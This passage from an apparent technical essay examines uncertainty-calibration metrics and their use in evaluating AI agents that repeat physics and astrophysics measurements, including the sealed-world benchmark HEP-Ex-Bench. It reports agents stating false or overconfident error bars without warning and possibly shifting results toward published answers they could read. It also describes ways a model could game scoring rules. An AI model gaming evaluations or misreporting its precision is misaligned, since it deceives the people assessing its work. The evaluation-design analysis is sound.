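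ENCE also ignores which error belongs to which error bar within a group. Suppose all the data form one group, half of the predictions have σ = 1 and the other half σ = 3, and the RMSE of each half equals its σ. If someone shuffles the error bars at random among the predictions, the RMV and RMSE are both still √5 and the ENCE is still 0, but the mean squared z rises from 1 to about 2.8. Sorting by σ limits the problem, since error bars in the same group are then similar.

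### What heavy tails do to these averages

Squaring gives large values most of the weight in an average. In Bailey's survey of published measurements, the tails were so heavy that an average of squared differences would sometimes never converge, and machine-learned predictions can have the same problem. Pernot (2024), *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined nine published data sets of 2,040 to 13,885 predictions each, whose developers had already recalibrated the uncertainties.

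He tested each data set with two statistics, the mean squared z and the relative calibration error, (RMV − RMSE)/RMV. The relative calibration error is the ENCE calculation for all the data at once, with the sign kept. Its target is 0, and a positive value means that the error bars are too wide. He estimated a 95% confidence interval for each statistic by bootstrapping, which means recalculating it on thousands of random resamples of the data. A data set passed a test if the interval contained the target.

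Both tests follow from the same assumption, so they should agree. They disagreed on five of the nine data sets, including three of these:

| Data set | Predictions | Relative calibration error | Mean squared z |
|---|---|---|---|
| logP | 5,000 | −0.013 (pass) | 0.97 (pass) |
| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 2,040 | 0.099 (fail) | 0.85 (fail) |
| Perovskite crystals, linear model | 3,836 | 0.055 (pass) | 1.23 (fail) |
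| Perovskite crystals, Gaussian process | 3,818 | 0.092 (narrow fail) | 0.98 (pass) |
| QM9 energies | 13,885 | −0.26 (narrow fail) | 0.97 (pass) |

For the linear model of perovskites, the relative calibration error suggests error bars about 5% too wide, while the mean squared z suggests they are about 10% too narrow. Pernot traced much of the disagreement to a few very large stated uncertainties. These inflate the RMV but hardly affect the mean squared z, since dividing by a large σ gives a small z. When he removed the largest 5% of uncertainties, the two tests agreed better on three data sets, including this one and QM9.

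The mean squared z is the more robust of the two, but very large errors with ordinary error bars still distort it. Pernot fitted the z values with Student-t distributions, the heavy-tailed curves that Bailey also used. The lower a curve's degrees of freedom, the heavier its tails, and at 2 or below the variance is infinite. The fit for the perovskite Gaussian process gave 1.4 degrees of freedom. The model's mean squared z was 0.98, close to the ideal of 1, but if the fit is right, the expected value is infinite and the score is little evidence of calibration.

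He also simulated perfectly calibrated data sets of 5,000 predictions each, which should pass 95% of the time. With normal z values, the data sets passed the mean squared z test at that rate however much the stated uncertainties varied. With z values from a Student-t distribution, the test became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 only 65% of the data sets passed. The bootstrapped confidence intervals are too narrow in these cases because bootstrapping can only resample the extreme errors already in the data.

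Pernot recommends first checking the skewness of the squared z values, measured as the gap between their mean and median, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. He distrusts the mean squared z if the skewness is above 0.8. Two of the nine data sets exceeded this limit, as did nearly half of 33 more data sets of material properties that he then checked. The two tests agreed on only 14 of the 33. One data set had a very large mean squared z but still passed because its confidence interval was so wide.

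Heavy tails persist in newer work. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) reports the excess kurtosis of a model's errors, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a normal distribution. The excess kurtosis was about 34 and 35 for two measures of surface roughness and 176 for roundness. These are raw errors, and their tails would matter less if the model's stated uncertainties were also large where its errors were large. Pernot found that z values usually have lighter tails than the errors.

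Coverage avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of each miss. Pernot endorses this kind of check in the title of a follow-up paper, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024).

### Simulating the value a calibrated model would get

Since ENCE has no fixed target, an evaluator can try to simulate one. The procedure in Pernot's paper on simulated reference values has four steps:

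1. Choose a distribution for z with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the normal distribution.
2. Multiply a random draw from it by each stated σ. This produces a set of artificial errors for which the model's uncertainties are exactly right.
3. Calculate the ENCE of the artificial errors, and repeat about 10,000 times.
4. Take the average as the reference value, and check whether it lies in the bootstrapped confidence interval of the real ENCE.

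Pernot found that the simulated ENCE depends strongly on the distribution shape assumed in step 1, and that z was clearly not normal in seven or eight of his nine data sets. With groups of 100, a Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom gives a reference value about 1.5 times the one from a normal distribution. A model could therefore fail against one reference value and pass against the other, as happened with one of the nine data sets. The mean squared z avoids this problem because its target is 1 for either shape.

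Pernot advises running the simulation with both distributions. If the reference values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the evaluator should not use that statistic to decide whether a model is calibrated. The same caution applies to *Solar-GECO* (2025), which presents a model of solar cells, groups its predictions by σ and compares σ with the average absolute error. It uses an expected ratio of error to σ of 0.80, which is correct for normal errors, but the ratio is 0.75 for a Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom.

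ENCE remains popular. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of medical sensor signals, uses it with 15 groups but notes Pernot's finding that outliers distort it. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) rates it one of the two most dependable of the metrics it tested on 26 data sets. It also reports that the metrics often contradict each other, so a developer could pick whichever one makes a recalibration look successful.

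This conflicts with Pernot's view less than it seems to. Wibbeke and colleagues judged metrics by whether they rank results in the same order as other metrics, which matters when a developer compares a model before and after recalibration on the same data. Pernot asked whether a metric's value can show that a model is calibrated, and ENCE lacks a dependable target for that purpose. The metrics that Wibbeke and colleagues describe also don't include the mean squared z, so their ranking does not show whether an evaluator should prefer it to ENCE.

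## AI agents repeating published physics measurements

Unlike a machine-learned chemistry model, an AI agent that repeats a physics measurement produces only a few results, and each reference value is a published measurement with its own uncertainty. A small normalised error may mean that the agent measured well and judged its accuracy correctly, but it can also result from a very wide error bar, data shared by the two measurements, or the agent having read the published answer.

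### How the agents made their measurements

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents archived data from particle colliders and short prompts describing what to measure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Five of the six main analyses used data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former electron–positron collider LEP. The sixth used data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider.

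The agents decided which collisions to keep, estimated the backgrounds and uncertainties, fitted the result and wrote it up, while other agents reviewed each stage. The analysis agents developed each analysis without looking at the real data in the region that contains the signal, then tested it on a random 10% of those data. The system then paused until a human approved the full run. A complete analysis took about ten hours.

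The agents stated two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from the limited number of collisions and shrinks as the data grow. Systematic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of things like the detector's efficiency, and more collisions don't usually reduce it. The total is

σ = √(statistical² + systematic²)

For the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak force, the agents stated a statistical uncertainty of 0.003 GeV and a systematic uncertainty of 0.040 GeV, so nearly all of the total uncertainty is systematic. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) explains that an analyst can't estimate from the data themselves a systematic uncertainty that all the measurements share. Comparing the result with an outside reference value is therefore an important test of the agents' judgement.

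### The nine pulls

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published values. They computed each pull as

pull = (agent's value − published value) / √(σ_agent² + σ_published²)

which is the zeta score of the laboratory comparisons under another name. The last column below divides the agent's uncertainty by the published one.

| Quantity | Agent's value | Published value | Pull | Ratio of uncertainties |
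|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1638 ± 0.0402 | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nanobarns) | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 41.559 ± 0.058 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.864 ± 0.171 | 2.9840 ± 0.0082 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of hadronic Z decays that produce bottom quarks | 0.21421 ± 0.0228 | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | −0.1 | 16 |
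| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.07025 ± 0.0253 | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.23691 ± 0.0047 | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1064 ± 0.0198 | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

Eight of the nine pulls are between −2 and 2. The mean squared z is about 1.75 for all nine and 0.55 without the Z boson width. Neither value shows that the agents are miscalibrated, because calibrated agents could get either by chance with so few results.

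The nine numbers are also not independent, because they come from four analyses. One analysis produced the first four rows, so if the agents misjudged the detector's efficiency there, the mistake could affect all four rows.

The table also leaves out some quantities that the agents had to measure, such as the share of decays that produce charm quarks, which the prompt for the bottom-quark analysis asked for. An evaluator using pulls as a score should list the quantities before the agents start, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.

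### Why the Z boson width missed

The Z boson is so short-lived that its mass has no single sharp value, and the spread is called its width. Physicists measure the width by colliding particles at energies on and around the peak in Z production and comparing how often collisions at each energy produce a Z boson. In their write-up, the agents traced the error to collisions away from the peak. The share of collisions that passed their selection varied with energy, and they had not fully corrected for this. The width depends largely on the ratio of off-peak to on-peak rates, so the remaining error lowered their result.

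The agents' systematic uncertainty for the width, 0.009 GeV, was too small to cover this effect. A total uncertainty of about 0.022 GeV, instead of 0.0124 GeV, would have brought the pull to −2. Moreno and colleagues describe a similar pattern in all the analyses, in which the agents correctly identified problems but often did not fix them. A written caveat does not change the pull, so an evaluator who wants to give credit for caveats needs a separate score.

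The probability that a calibrated agent with normal errors would have at least one pull this large in nine independent results is about 0.7%. But published physics is not that well calibrated. In Bailey's survey, 7.5% of the differences between particle physics measurements were larger than three combined uncertainties. At that rate, the chance of at least one such difference in nine is about 50%. The miss shows that this error bar was too small, but not that the agents are less reliable than physicists.

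### Small pulls from wide error bars

The Higgs signal strength is the rate at which Higgs bosons decay to a pair of tau particles, divided by the rate that the Standard Model predicts. The agents' 1.20 ± 1.13 is only 0.16 combined uncertainties from the published 1.01 ± 0.41. But as in laboratory comparisons, a result with a wide enough error bar passes this test regardless of the quality of the measurement. With the agents' uncertainty, any value between −1.4 and 3.4 would have been within 2 combined uncertainties of the published one. Their result is also compatible with a signal strength of 0, which would mean that Higgs bosons do not decay to taus.

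Moreno and colleagues warn against reading too much into this pull and the one for the strong coupling, which measures the strength of the force between quarks. The agents' value for the coupling is 9.8% below the published world average, but they stated an uncertainty of about 17%, so the pull is only −0.6. The bottom-quark asymmetry also passes, although it is 24% too low. The width fails even though it is off by 1.8%.

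Wide error bars can still reflect the actual uncertainty. The agents had about 11.5 inverse femtobarns of Higgs data, a measure of the number of collisions, while CMS had 19.7 at the same energy and more data at a lower one. The agents also had fewer simulated collisions and less precise corrections for the detector. Moreno and colleagues estimate that with inputs like those CMS had, the same analysis would have an expected uncertainty of about 0.65. That is still 1.6 times the published 0.41, and they attribute the remaining difference to how the agents designed the analysis.

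Some of the Higgs uncertainty came from the agents' prompt, which specified an uncertainty of 10–15% on the rate of Z boson production, the main background, because the open data lacked some detector corrections. A score based on this pull therefore partly measures the prompt writer's judgement. To test the agents alone, an evaluator would have to leave such instructions out or give the same ones to every agent.

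Human physicists also overstate uncertainties. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* criticises experimenters who guess a systematic uncertainty, inflate the guess in case someone proves them wrong, and call the result "conservative". Inflating the uncertainty makes the pull smaller, so scoring by pull would favour this practice.

The pull also depends on the choice of reference value. Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, point out that recent values of the strong coupling from the thrust distribution, one kind of electron–positron data, are around 0.1136 ± 0.0012. That is almost three combined uncertainties below the world average of 0.1180 ± 0.0009, and physicists have not resolved the discrepancy. The agents' uncertainty is so large that either reference gives a small pull, but a more precise agent that reported 0.1140 ± 0.0015 would have a pull of −2.3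 against the world average and +0.2 against the thrust value.

### Which uncertainty goes in the denominator

Moreno and colleagues calculate pulls with two different denominators. In their table, they combine the agent's uncertainty with the published one. In their plot, they use the agent's uncertainty alone, which makes the width's pull −3.6 instead of −3.4. The difference is small because the published uncertainties are much smaller than the agents'.

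The combined denominator assumes that the errors of the two measurements are unrelated, which is doubtful here. For six of the nine quantities, the reference is ALEPH's own published value, so the agents and the original physicists probably analysed many of the same collisions. If those collisions contained an unusual number of one type of decay, both results would shift in the same direction.

The physicist Roger Barlow, in *Systematic Errors*, gives the uncertainty of the difference between two results whose errors have a correlation ρ:

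σ_Δ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

The last term accounts for the errors they share, which cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Barlow explains that two analyses of the same data should therefore agree much better than their statistical uncertainties suggest. For the width, the effect of ρ is

- ρ = 0: σ_Δ = √(0.0124² + 0.0043²) = 0.0131 GeV, and the pull is −3.4
- ρ = 0.5: σ_Δ = √(0.0124² + 0.0043² − 0.0124 × 0.0043) = 0.0109 GeV, and the pull is −4.1

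The same correlation would change the pull for the Z boson's mass only from −0.61 to −0.64, because the agents' uncertainty is 13 times the published one. Correlation matters most when the two uncertainties are similar, so it will matter more as agents become more precise.

Moreno and colleagues do not estimate the correlation, and the true value is probably different for each quantity. There is a simple rule for one special case. If the published analysis used all of the agent's collisions and some more, and both errors are purely statistical, then

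σ_Δ² = σ_agent² − σ_published²

*Cross Section Measurements of Deuteron Electro-Disintegration at Very High Recoil Momenta* (2020) uses this rule to check whether changing the data selection alters a result. A difference passes below 2σ_Δ, fails above 4σ_Δ, and requires judgement in between. For the width, the rule gives a pull of −3.8. This pull is only a rough guide, because more than half of the variance the agents stated for the width is systematic.

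### Agents that can read the answer

The agents could also look up the values they were trying to reproduce. Agents working on ALEPH data could search a library of the experiment's papers, and the instructions for every analysis required agents to survey two or three published analyses before choosing a strategy. The prompt for the Higgs analysis named the CMS paper that contains the reference value. In an earlier run on data from DELPHI, another LEP detector, the prompt for the number of neutrino types included the published result, 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Moreno and colleagues do not report numerical results from that run.

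Reading the literature is part of a physicist's work and helped the agents choose sensible methods, but it weakens the pull as a test of calibration. Suppose an agent's errors are typically twice as large as it states, so its mean squared z is 4. If it shifts each result halfway towards the published value, its errors halve and its mean squared z falls to 1. The agent now looks calibrated, but its error bars would still be half as large as they should be for a quantity that nobody had measured before.

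The shift need not be deliberate. An agent that gets an unexpected result may look for mistakes until the result looks right and then stop. The first full fit of the Higgs data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents found that they had assumed an arbitrary 35% uncertainty on the rate of a background from top quarks, even though they had already measured that background directly. When they used the measurement in the fit, the signal strength moved to 1.20 ± 1.13, close to both the Standard Model prediction and the published value.

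The correction improved the analysis, since a measured background is better than an arbitrary assumption. However, the agents made it after seeing the result, and it is impossible to know whether they would have found the problem if the first fit had given 1.0. Hiding the data while the agents design an analysis prevents them from tuning the analysis to their own result, but it does not hide the published result.

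The two Higgs fits also illustrate Barlow's point about shared data. Both used the same collisions, and the second added information to the first. If the rule for shared data applies, σ_Δ is √(1.20² − 1.13²) = 0.40, and the difference of 0.86 between the fits is 2.1σ_Δ. That is a large change for a reanalysis of the same data, even though both fits have small pulls against the published value. If the fits were independent, the same difference would be an unremarkable 0.5 combined uncertainties.

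The nine pulls can't show whether any result was copied. The share of bottom quarks is the closest match, at 0.07 combined uncertainties from the published value. A calibrated agent would come that close by chance on about 6% of results, and on at least one of nine independent results about 40% of the time.

Badea and colleagues used the published answer more openly. They guided Claude and Codex agents through a measurement of thrust, which describes how strongly the particles from a collision line up along one axis. The physicists gave the agents the published ALEPH paper as context and checked the selection and the final distribution against it. This comparison is a good way to catch mistakes, but it can't also serve as an independent test of the error bars.

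### One run per analysis

Moreno and colleagues ran each analysis once. They note that the same prompt can lead agents to markedly different strategies, but they lacked the budget to measure how much the results vary. They did repeat the Higgs analysis once with an agent based on GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. The GPT-5.5 agent's result was near or somewhat above the Standard Model's prediction, while Fable 5's best estimate was negative, though within about one standard deviation of the prediction.

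A single run can't show whether the agent's stated uncertainty covers the variation caused by its own choices. An evaluator could run the same prompt many times and compare the spread of the results with the stated uncertainties. The spread should not be much larger than the stated σ. It could well be smaller, because every run uses the same data and so shares the same statistical error.

### Repeated runs in astrophysics

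Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an open-source system of cooperating AI agents for astrophysics, on 18 tasks. Fourteen asked for a calculation with CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. On each of these 14 tasks, they compared three systems and ran each system ten times, for a total of 420 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 for using the right settings and producing the right curve.

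GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 0 without an agent system because its code failed in about 91% of runs. CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation scored 0.15. It produced usable output in 62% of runs, but in about 47% of all runs the output was wrong even though the settings were mostly right. With the documentation, its average score rose to 0.85, but it still nearly always failed on two of the tasks. In one, most runs left out a setting and gave values wrong by a factor of about 100,000, with no error message.

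These rates come from an old and weak model, so they are poor evidence of how often current agents fail. The calculations also had no stated uncertainties, so they do not test calibration. CMBAgent ran each of the other four tasks five times, planning a longer analysis of real data and reporting its estimates with error bars.

| Task | Runs completed | Score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the universe from supernovae | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | Reported a Hubble constant that the data could not determine |
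| Dark matter in the galaxy NGC 3198 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | Estimated masses differed by a factor of nearly 1,000 |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 5 of 5 | 0.73 | Runs disagreed on the form of the model and its values |
| Galaxies that bend light | 1 of 5 | 0.00 | Four runs failed; the fifth was about 4σ off |

In all four tasks, the agents failed to warn of the problems that Rawat and Flek found. The exoplanet task shows why one run is not enough. The task was to estimate the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and radius changes, and the published value is 127 ± 17 Earth masses. Three runs gave about 127, 118 and 203, so an evaluator who saw only the first would have concluded that the agent reproduced the published value.

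The score in the table is also a normalised error, but it leaves out the agent's uncertainty:

score = 1 − |agent's value − published value| / (3 × σ_published), or 0 if this is negative

Rawat and Flek average this measure over the parameters in each task. Like the z score in laboratory comparisons, it measures accuracy, not calibration. One run on NGC 3198 shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The run gave the logarithm of the dark matter mass as 12.90, with a lower error bar of 0.05, and the dark matter concentration as 1.19, with an upper error bar of 0.21. The published values are 11.97 ± 0.15 and 6.8 ± 2.0.

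| Error divided by | Mass | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Published uncertainty | 6.2 | −2.8 |
| Both uncertainties combined | 5.9 | −2.8 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 19 | −27 |

The combined pull for the concentration is in the range where laboratories would issue a warning instead of a fail. But the agent gave an uncertainty of about 0.2 and missed by 5.6. The large published uncertainty hides most of this overconfidence in the combined pull, but dividing the error by the agent's uncertainty alone shows it.

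### A Hubble constant that the data could not determine

The supernova task had the highest score but also the clearest example of a false error bar. The agents fitted a catalogue of 580 supernovae. The Supernova Cosmology Project's *Introduction to the SCP Union2.1 Compilation* tabulates their distances and redshifts. The agents had to estimate the share of the universe's energy that is dark energy and the Hubble constant, H₀, which is the universe's current expansion rate.

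One typical run gave a dark energy share of 0.722 ± 0.019, close to the published 0.720 ± 0.020. Both values come from the same supernovae, so any errors in the supernova data would affect both. The match therefore shows that the agents could reproduce the fit, but not that 0.019 is the right uncertainty.

The same run reported H₀ as 69.99 ± 0.34 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Supernovae alone can't determine this number. Their observed brightness m, in magnitudes, depends on their true brightness M and on H₀ through

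m = M − 5 log₁₀ H₀ + (a term that depends on redshift and dark energy)

If H₀ is 10% higher and M is 0.21 magnitudes higher, m stays the same. Without a separate measurement of M, any value of H₀ fits the data equally well.

Rawat and Flek criticise the agents for adding H₀ as a free parameter, but they asked for H₀ and its uncertainty in their own prompt. Their stronger criticism is that the agents did not warn that the data could not determine H₀. They attribute the result to the agents' prior, the starting assumption that H₀ was equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90. That prior is centred on 70, but its standard deviation is 11.5, about 34 times the stated uncertainty, so it can't explain the narrow error bar.

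A more likely explanation is that the table lists distance moduli (m − M), which can only be calculated by assuming a value for M. A fit that treats this assumption as exact can only return the H₀ that goes with it, and since the fit returned 69.99, that H₀ was probably 70. The ±0.34 is then the uncertainty in recovering the assumed value. If M were uncertain by just 0.1 magnitudes, H₀ would be uncertain by about 4.6%, or 3.2 kilometres per second per megaparsec, more than nine times the agent's stated uncertainty.

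An evaluator who used 70 as the reference value would calculate a pull of −0.03 and see no problem. A better test is to add 0.2 to every distance modulus in the table before giving it to the agents, which is equivalent to assuming a different M. The fitted H₀ would drop to about 64 with an equally small error bar, even though the supernovae would be the same.

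## HEP-Ex-Bench: simulated collider data with a hidden true value

When an agent measures a quantity that has a published value, a small pull may only mean that the agent has read the answer. Evaluators can avoid this by simulating the data, because they then choose the true value and can keep it secret. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a high-energy physics benchmark built this way. It uses the logarithmic score, which penalises error bars that are too wide or too narrow. The team includes all six physicists behind the study of ALEPH and CMS data.

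### Sealed worlds

An agent receives a task, one simulated data set to practise on (the public world), a simulation of the detector with its standard settings, and a contract that fixes the output format. It has up to 7.5 hours and can look up published methods on the web. It then submits a program that carries out the whole analysis. The evaluators freeze the program and run it offline on further simulated data sets, called sealed worlds.

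Each sealed world has its own true value. The Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV in one world, rather than the real 125 GeV, and another world might contain no Higgs bosons. The detector's behaviour also varies. The evaluators prepared a standard version of the detector and twelve altered versions that shift and blur the particles' momenta and change how often the detector identifies them. A program that reports a remembered value, or fits only the public world, will therefore be wrong in most sealed worlds.

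The ranking of analyses also depends on the number of worlds. In a small simulation, Novák and colleagues compared an expert analysis with seven kinds of faulty analysis. On a single world with the real Higgs mass, a program that always reported 125 GeV beat the expert analysis. On ten worlds with different masses, each faulty analysis scored worse than the expert analysis at least 96% of the time.

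### The logarithmic score for a normal distribution

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the stated distribution gives to the true value. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose an agent reports the value x with standard uncertainty σ, and the true value is t. If the stated distribution is normal, its density at t is

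f(t) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − t)² / (2σ²))

With z = (x − t)/σ, the negative logarithm is

−ln f(t) = ½z² + ln σ + ½ ln(2π)

The last term is the same for every agent, so an evaluator can drop it. The penalty is then

L = ½z² + ln σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and an agent can shrink it by stating a larger σ. The second term rises with σ, which discourages this. The melting point estimate in the first section was wrong by 6 °C, so its penalty is 18 with a σ of 1 °C, 2.5 with 4 °C, 2.3 with 6 °C and 3.7 with 40 °C. Changing the unit would change ln σ by the same amount for every agent, so the ranking would stay the same.

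### Why stating the typical error gives the best expected score

Let s be the agent's true typical error, so that its average squared error is s². The average of z² is then s²/σ², and the expected penalty is

E(L) = s² / (2σ²) + ln σ

Its derivative with respect to σ is

dE(L)/dσ = −s²/σ³ + 1/σ = (σ² − s²) / σ³

The derivative is negative when σ < s and positive when σ > s, so the expected penalty has a single minimum at σ = s. As with the mean squared z, this holds for any error distribution with finite variance. If the agent is biased, s² includes the squared bias.

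If an agent states c times its typical error, its expected penalty exceeds the minimum by 1/(2c²) + ln c − ½.

| Stated σ, as a multiple of the typical error | Extra expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 47.2 |
| 1/3 | 2.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.81 |

The score penalizes understating the uncertainty more than overstating it by the same factor. For a factor of three, the penalty is more than four times as large.

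A formula can include both the error and the uncertainty and still be a bad score. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the example of the squared error plus σ², which rewards an agent for claiming certainty because its expected value is best at σ = 0.

### Scaling the score against an expert analysis

An error of 0.3 GeV may be excellent in one task and poor in another, so the benchmark needs a standard of comparison. For each task, the physicists wrote an expert analysis that follows a published CMS method, and they ran it on the same sealed worlds. In each world, the agent's penalty is

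Δ = ln(σ / σ_expert) + ½(z² − 1)

This is the agent's L minus the L of an expert analysis with a pull of exactly 1. The first term, which the paper calls the precision term, is negative if the agent's error bar is narrower than the expert's. The second, the pull term, averages zero if the agent's error bars are the right size. If the agent has the same σ as the expert, the penalty is 0 for a pull of 1, 1.5 for a pull of 2 and 4 for a pull of 3.

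The benchmark averages Δ over the worlds and converts it to a score:

S = e^(−2Δ)

For a calibrated agent, S is about (σ_expert/σ)². Statistical uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of collisions, so S is roughly the share of the data that the expert analysis would need to match the agent's precision. A calibrated agent whose error bars are twice as wide as the expert's scores about 25%, because the expert analysis could match that precision with a quarter of the data. The published result is S divided by the expert analysis's score on the same worlds.

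These percentages also include penalties for other faults, such as a statistical model that fits the data badly, a slow program or a missing source of uncertainty. Each penalty has a weight below 1, but the worst possible result on the check of fit would by itself cut the score to 8%. An evaluator interested only in calibration should look at the pull term, which Novák and colleagues also report separately.

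### When the normal shape fails

The formula for L uses only the reported value and σ. Lindgren points out that it therefore cannot distinguish between distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. This matters for quantities such as the Higgs signal strength, whose distribution is lopsided because the data contain few signal collisions.

In the two tasks that measure properties of the Higgs boson, the agent's program therefore hands over its likelihood, a function that gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the quantity. For the signal strength, the evaluators convert the likelihood into a density p and calculate

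Δ = −ln p(t) − H(p_expert)

H is the entropy, which is the average logarithmic score that a density would get if the true values followed it. For a normal distribution, H is ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + ½. Subtracting this from the agent's logarithmic score gives the earlier formula for Δ, which is therefore a special case.

The shape of the reported distribution affects the score. Suppose the data imply that a signal strength μ has the density e^(−μ) for μ ≥ 0, which has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If the true values follow this density, an agent that reports it gets an average logarithmic score of 1. An agent that reports a normal distribution, 1 ± 1, gets 1.42, although its mean and σ are correct and its mean squared z is 1. The difference of 0.42 would cut S to 43% of its value.

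AI models can also exploit scoring rules for full densities. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the true values were discrete, so the logarithmic score encouraged artificially high densities at exactly those values. If an evaluator's true values are all whole numbers, the same score would reward an AI model for putting tall, narrow spikes on whole numbers.

### What the benchmark does with a misreported error bar

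For the Higgs tasks, the evaluators refit the agent's likelihood and take the measurement from the refit, so the error bar in the agent's written report does not affect Δ. This probably explains a surprising result from tests in which they deliberately altered the expert analysis and scored the altered versions on the Higgs mass task.

| Planted fault | Score, relative to the expert analysis |
|---|---|
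| States uncertainties three times too large | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| Understates its uncertainties | 34% |
| Skips the calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half of the worlds | 1% |
| Reports a remembered value | below 1% |

By the formula for Δ, an error bar three times too wide should cut the score to 27%. The planted version lost only 12%, presumably because its likelihood was still correct. A separate check compares the reported uncertainty with the refitted one, but penalises it only for being too small. The penalty is the logarithm of the factor by which the uncertainty is understated, with a weight of 0.5. Understating the uncertainty threefold would therefore cut the score to a third, close to the 34% in the table.

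The Higgs scores therefore test whether the agent built a calibrated statistical model. They only weakly test the error bar in the agent's report, particularly when that error bar is too wide. An evaluator who wants to test the reported error bar has to put it into the logarithmic score directly.

### Missing results

If an agent's program crashes or returns nothing usable, the evaluators penalize it, because dropping those worlds would let an agent skip the difficult ones. They score the world as if the agent had reported the middle of the range of values the task allows, with the spread of that range as its uncertainty. An agent that had learned nothing from the data would give this answer.

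One of the prompts for the Higgs mass task gives a range of 100 to 200 GeV. The middle is 150 GeV and, if all masses are equally likely, the standard deviation is 29 GeV. With an expert uncertainty of 0.3 GeV and a true mass of 125 GeV, the penalty is

Δ = ln(29 / 0.3) + ½((25 / 29)² − 1) = 4.57 − 0.13 = 4.4

Novák and colleagues give the typical penalty as about 4.5. A program that fails on half of the worlds and matches the expert on the rest has an average penalty of 2.25 and a score of 1%.

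An agent with the expert's precision scores worse than a crashed run if its pull is larger than about 3.2, so a confident wrong answer is penalized more than no answer. But an honest agent has no reason to crash on purpose, because it can state the wide distribution used to score a crash, or a narrower one if it has learned something. The penalty cannot fall below zero, so a crash never scores better than the expert's result.

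### A small bias shared by every world

A bias that is small compared with σ is hard to see in any one world, because it looks like ordinary scatter. The benchmark therefore also combines the errors from all N worlds, giving more weight to those with smaller uncertainties:

σ* = 1 / √(sum of 1/σ²)

z* = σ* × (sum of (x − t)/σ²)

z* is the combined pull. If every σ is the same, it is the mean z multiplied by √N.

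Suppose an agent measures the Higgs mass in 40 worlds and states σ = 0.30 GeV each time. Its results scatter by 0.30 GeV, but they are 0.15 GeV too high on average because it has not corrected the muon energy scale. The mean squared z is about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. A calibrated agent would get a value at least this high about 13% of the time, so it is weak evidence of the bias. Coverage is weak evidence too, because 92% of the 95% intervals still contain the true value.

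The combined uncertainty is 0.30/√40 = 0.047 GeV, so the combined pull is 0.15/0.047 = 3.2. A calibrated agent would get a combined pull at least this large in either direction less than 0.2% of the time.

The benchmark adds (z*² − 1)/(2N) to the average penalty. In the example, the expected penalty from the single worlds is 0.125, and the combined pull adds another 0.125, which lowers the score from 78% to 61%. The added term does not grow with the number of worlds, because z*² grows in proportion to N and the formula divides by N. The combined pull therefore always doubles the penalty for a shared bias. More worlds make the bias easier to distinguish from chance.

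The added term slightly rewards overstating σ, because it falls as σ rises and has no ln σ to balance it. The best σ to state is larger than the typical error by a factor of √(1 + 1/N), or 1% for 40 worlds and 5% for ten. Even with ten worlds, exploiting this would improve an agent's score by only about 0.5%.

### Tasks and scores

The benchmark has four tasks. Two are measurements of the Higgs boson, and two are calibrations, in which the agent has to find corrections for the detector's errors.

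| Task | What the agent estimates | Sealed worlds | Model with the best session |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiggsLepMass | Mass and signal strength of the Higgs boson | 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HiggsWidth | Width and signal strength of the Higgs boson | 30 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| LepCalib | Corrections for electrons and muons | 10 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| JetCalib | Corrections for jets (sprays of particles) | 10 or 32 (the paper gives both) | Gemini 4 Argon |

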